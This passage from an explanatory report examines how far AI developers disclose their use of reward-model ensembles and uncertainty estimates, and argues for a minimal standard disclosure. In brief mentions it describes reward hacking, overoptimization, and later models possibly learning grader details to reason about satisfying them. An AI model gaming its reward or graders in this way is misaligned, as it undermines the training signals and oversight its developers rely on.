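|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Published method, 2023 | Stated use, 2025 (Gemma 3) | Published method, 2022 | Published method, 2023 | Stated use, 2023 (Gemini) |
| OpenAI | Published method, 2017 | – | Stated use, 2025 (GPT-5) | Published method, 2017 | Stated use, 2022 (InstructGPT) |
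| Anthropic | – | – | – | Published method, 2022 (labels) | Published method, 2022 |
| Meta | – | Stated use, 2024 (Llama 3) | Stated use, 2023 (Llama 2) | Stated use, 2023 (Llama 2, labels) | Stated use, 2023 (Llama 2) |
| DeepSeek | – | – | Stated use, 2025 (R1) | Stated use, 2025 (R1, labels) | Stated use, 2025 (R1) |
| Microsoft | – | – | Stated use, 2026 (MAI-Thinking-1) | Stated use, 2026 (MAI-Thinking-1, score probabilities) | Stated use, 2026 (MAI-Thinking-1) |

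A dash means that the developer's main accounts of reward modeling don't describe the method. For OpenAI, those accounts are the papers on InstructGPT and GPT-5's safety training, its 2017 work with DeepMind on robots and Atari games, and the training section of the GPT-6 Astra card. For Anthropic, they are the research papers from 2022 and 2023. The dashes for Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft are stronger evidence that the method wasn't used, because those companies described the training of particular released models at length.

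None of these documents states that a developer used a prediction ensemble to train a released language model. The stated uses of measured uncertainty are also narrower than the table may suggest. Meta's and DeepSeek's uses concern only labels, and Microsoft's reward can favor the less certain of two responses. None of the three companies describes lowering a response's reward because its score was uncertain.

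### How much silence can show

The evidential value of silence depends on how likely a developer would be to mention the method if it used it. Let p be the probability, before reading a document, that the developer uses a method, and let m be the probability that the document would mention the method if so. If the document is silent, the probability of use becomes

p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + 1 − p).

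Suppose the prior probability p that a developer uses the method is 0.5. If a detailed report would mention the method 90% of the time when it was used, silence lowers the probability of use to 9%. If a brief system card would mention it only 5% of the time, silence lowers that probability only to 49%.

Reinforcement learning can't run without a reward, so OpenAI certainly used some scorer or check, but the training section of the GPT-6 Astra card doesn't identify any. The section would therefore be very unlikely to mention an ensemble even if OpenAI used one, and the omission is almost no evidence that it didn't. Google names two scorers for Gemini 2.5, so its failure to mention ensembles is slightly stronger evidence, but its two paragraphs on post-training leave out a great deal.

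A few thorough reports can be better evidence than many system cards, because adding documents helps only if they are detailed. As an invented example, suppose half of all developers used prediction ensembles, and a detailed report from one of them would mention this 70% of the time. If developers decided independently, the chance that none of six detailed reports mentioned ensembles would be about 8%. With brief cards, which would mention a developer's use of ensembles 5% of the time, the chance would be about 86%. Real reports aren't independent, since developers copy each other's methods.

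### The case for undisclosed use

Researchers at Google and OpenAI have studied these methods, so both companies have the expertise to use them. Google used one published method, weight averaging, in a released Gemma model. If it found the method useful there, it has probably also tried it on Gemini, its more valuable product.

A developer can also use uncertainty in ways that are unlikely to appear in a short report. It might send responses to human labelers when two judges disagree, or drop prompts on which a judge gives inconsistent verdicts. Neither requires an ensemble of full-sized reward models, and a developer may consider both routine data cleaning.

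However, a company's published research on a method is weaker evidence that it uses the method than it may seem, because the same research can give its product teams good reasons not to adopt it. OpenAI's entry for ensembles in the table rests on experiments from 2017, when reward models were tiny. In Google's 2023 study, ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

### The case against

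Cost is one reason a developer might not estimate reward uncertainty, at least with diverse ensembles of large reward models. Another is that learned preference scores now have a smaller role in training. Google said it focused on verifiable and generative rewards for Gemini 2.5, and Interconnects describes the same shift in published training recipes. A developer has less reason to build an elaborate uncertainty estimate for a preference model that supplies only part of the reward.

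Google still includes a model of human preferences in Gemini 2.5's safety training, and generative judges also make errors. The shift to generative judges may have changed the form of uncertainty estimates, for example from disagreement among reward models to disagreement among repeated judgments. A search for the word "ensemble" would miss the latter.

The detailed open reports are better evidence against widespread use of uncertainty-aware reward modeling. Their developers explain gates, length limits and mixtures of scorers, but don't describe a penalty for disagreement among reward models. A developer willing to explain its length penalty would probably also mention an ensemble, especially one that improved results.

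The evidence makes it unlikely that ensembles of complete reward models are standard practice across the industry, but it is much weaker on whether one or two closed developers use them. Undisclosed use in closed models seems considerably more likely for weight averaging, which adds little overhead during training and already has two stated uses.

### The selection problem

The developers that disclose the most are not those with the strongest models, so their reports may not be representative. IBM, which scored highest on the Index, estimates that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost $10 million in total, including $2 million for post-training. Writer, which came second, spent about $7–8 million on its model. Wan and colleagues note that developers are most secretive about computation for the models thought to have used the most.

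Nathan Lambert, who worked on the research institute Ai2's fully open OLMo models, says on Interconnects that their training recipe stayed simple partly because Ai2 couldn't expand its organization to run a more complicated one. He considers a three-stage recipe of this kind "not representative of what all the frontier labs are doing". If open developers omit ensembles because they lack the staff or computation, their reports would understate how much larger companies use them.

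The direction of the bias is unclear, because greater resources make ensembles more affordable but may also make them less necessary. Larger reward models are more robust in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, so a company that can afford a very large one may have less need for an ensemble. Closed developers can also pay for more human comparisons, which reduces epistemic uncertainty directly.

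DeepSeek and Microsoft partly fill the gap, because they have trained very large models and described their rewards in detail. But the practices of these two companies don't show what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do.

### Reasons for secrecy

For 27 of the Index's 100 indicators, Anthropic said the information is "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property." Google acknowledged that it did not disclose information for 30 indicators and sometimes gave more specific reasons. It argued that details of training data could help attackers poison that data, and that compute figures, combined with other details, could reveal trade secrets and help people reverse-engineer its models.

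The commercial argument for secrecy applies fairly strongly to reward modeling. A competitor can measure a released model's performance but can't easily work out how its developer rewarded it. A rival would benefit from seeing a rubric that took months to refine, or from learning that an expensive method had failed. Wan and colleagues also cite copyright lawsuits as a reason for secrecy about data, but these have less to do with how a developer combines its scores.

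Security is another plausible reason not to disclose grader details. People who knew a judge's exact rubric could write feedback or web pages to exploit it. Descriptions of the graders could also enter the training data of later models, which might then reason about how to satisfy the graders. OpenAI already monitors its models for such reasoning.

These arguments justify withholding rubrics, prompts and reward-model weights, but not a general description of the method. Google, for example, named its method for Gemma 3 without revealing its improvements to the published version. Wan and colleagues make a similar argument about protections against model-weight theft. Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding other information, but both disclosed enough about these protections to earn the point that Wan and colleagues award for doing so.

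### What a minimal disclosure could contain

A useful disclosure could be very short. For an imaginary model, it might read:

> Learned scorers supplied the reward for 30% of our reinforcement learning prompts, and automatic checks supplied it for the rest. The preference score came from one model, made by averaging the weights of four models. We did not measure disagreement among the four. Any response with a safety score below 0.2 received the minimum reward. We stopped training when human ratings of new responses leveled off, although the preference score was still rising.

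The passage gives no rubric, architecture or training data. The 30% figure shows how much of the training depended on scorers the policy could exploit. The next two sentences distinguish weight averaging from a prediction ensemble and rule out a penalty for disagreement. The last sentence is perhaps the most valuable, because it states that overoptimization had begun and how the developer noticed.

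The sentence about disagreement matters because it is negative, and developers rarely list methods they didn't use. This makes their silence about a method hard to interpret. A standard form could offer three answers for each method: used, not used, and withheld. Even "withheld" would show that the developer had considered the question and that readers shouldn't assume the method wasn't used.

The Index could cover this with one new indicator, and there is some evidence that companies answer specific questions. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the US government had published nothing about how they protect model weights. In the 2025 Index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed such protections, and Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to new disclosures in response to the Index. They also gave companies example answers for the first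 time and found that this made the disclosures easier to compare.

Participation in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is voluntary, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.
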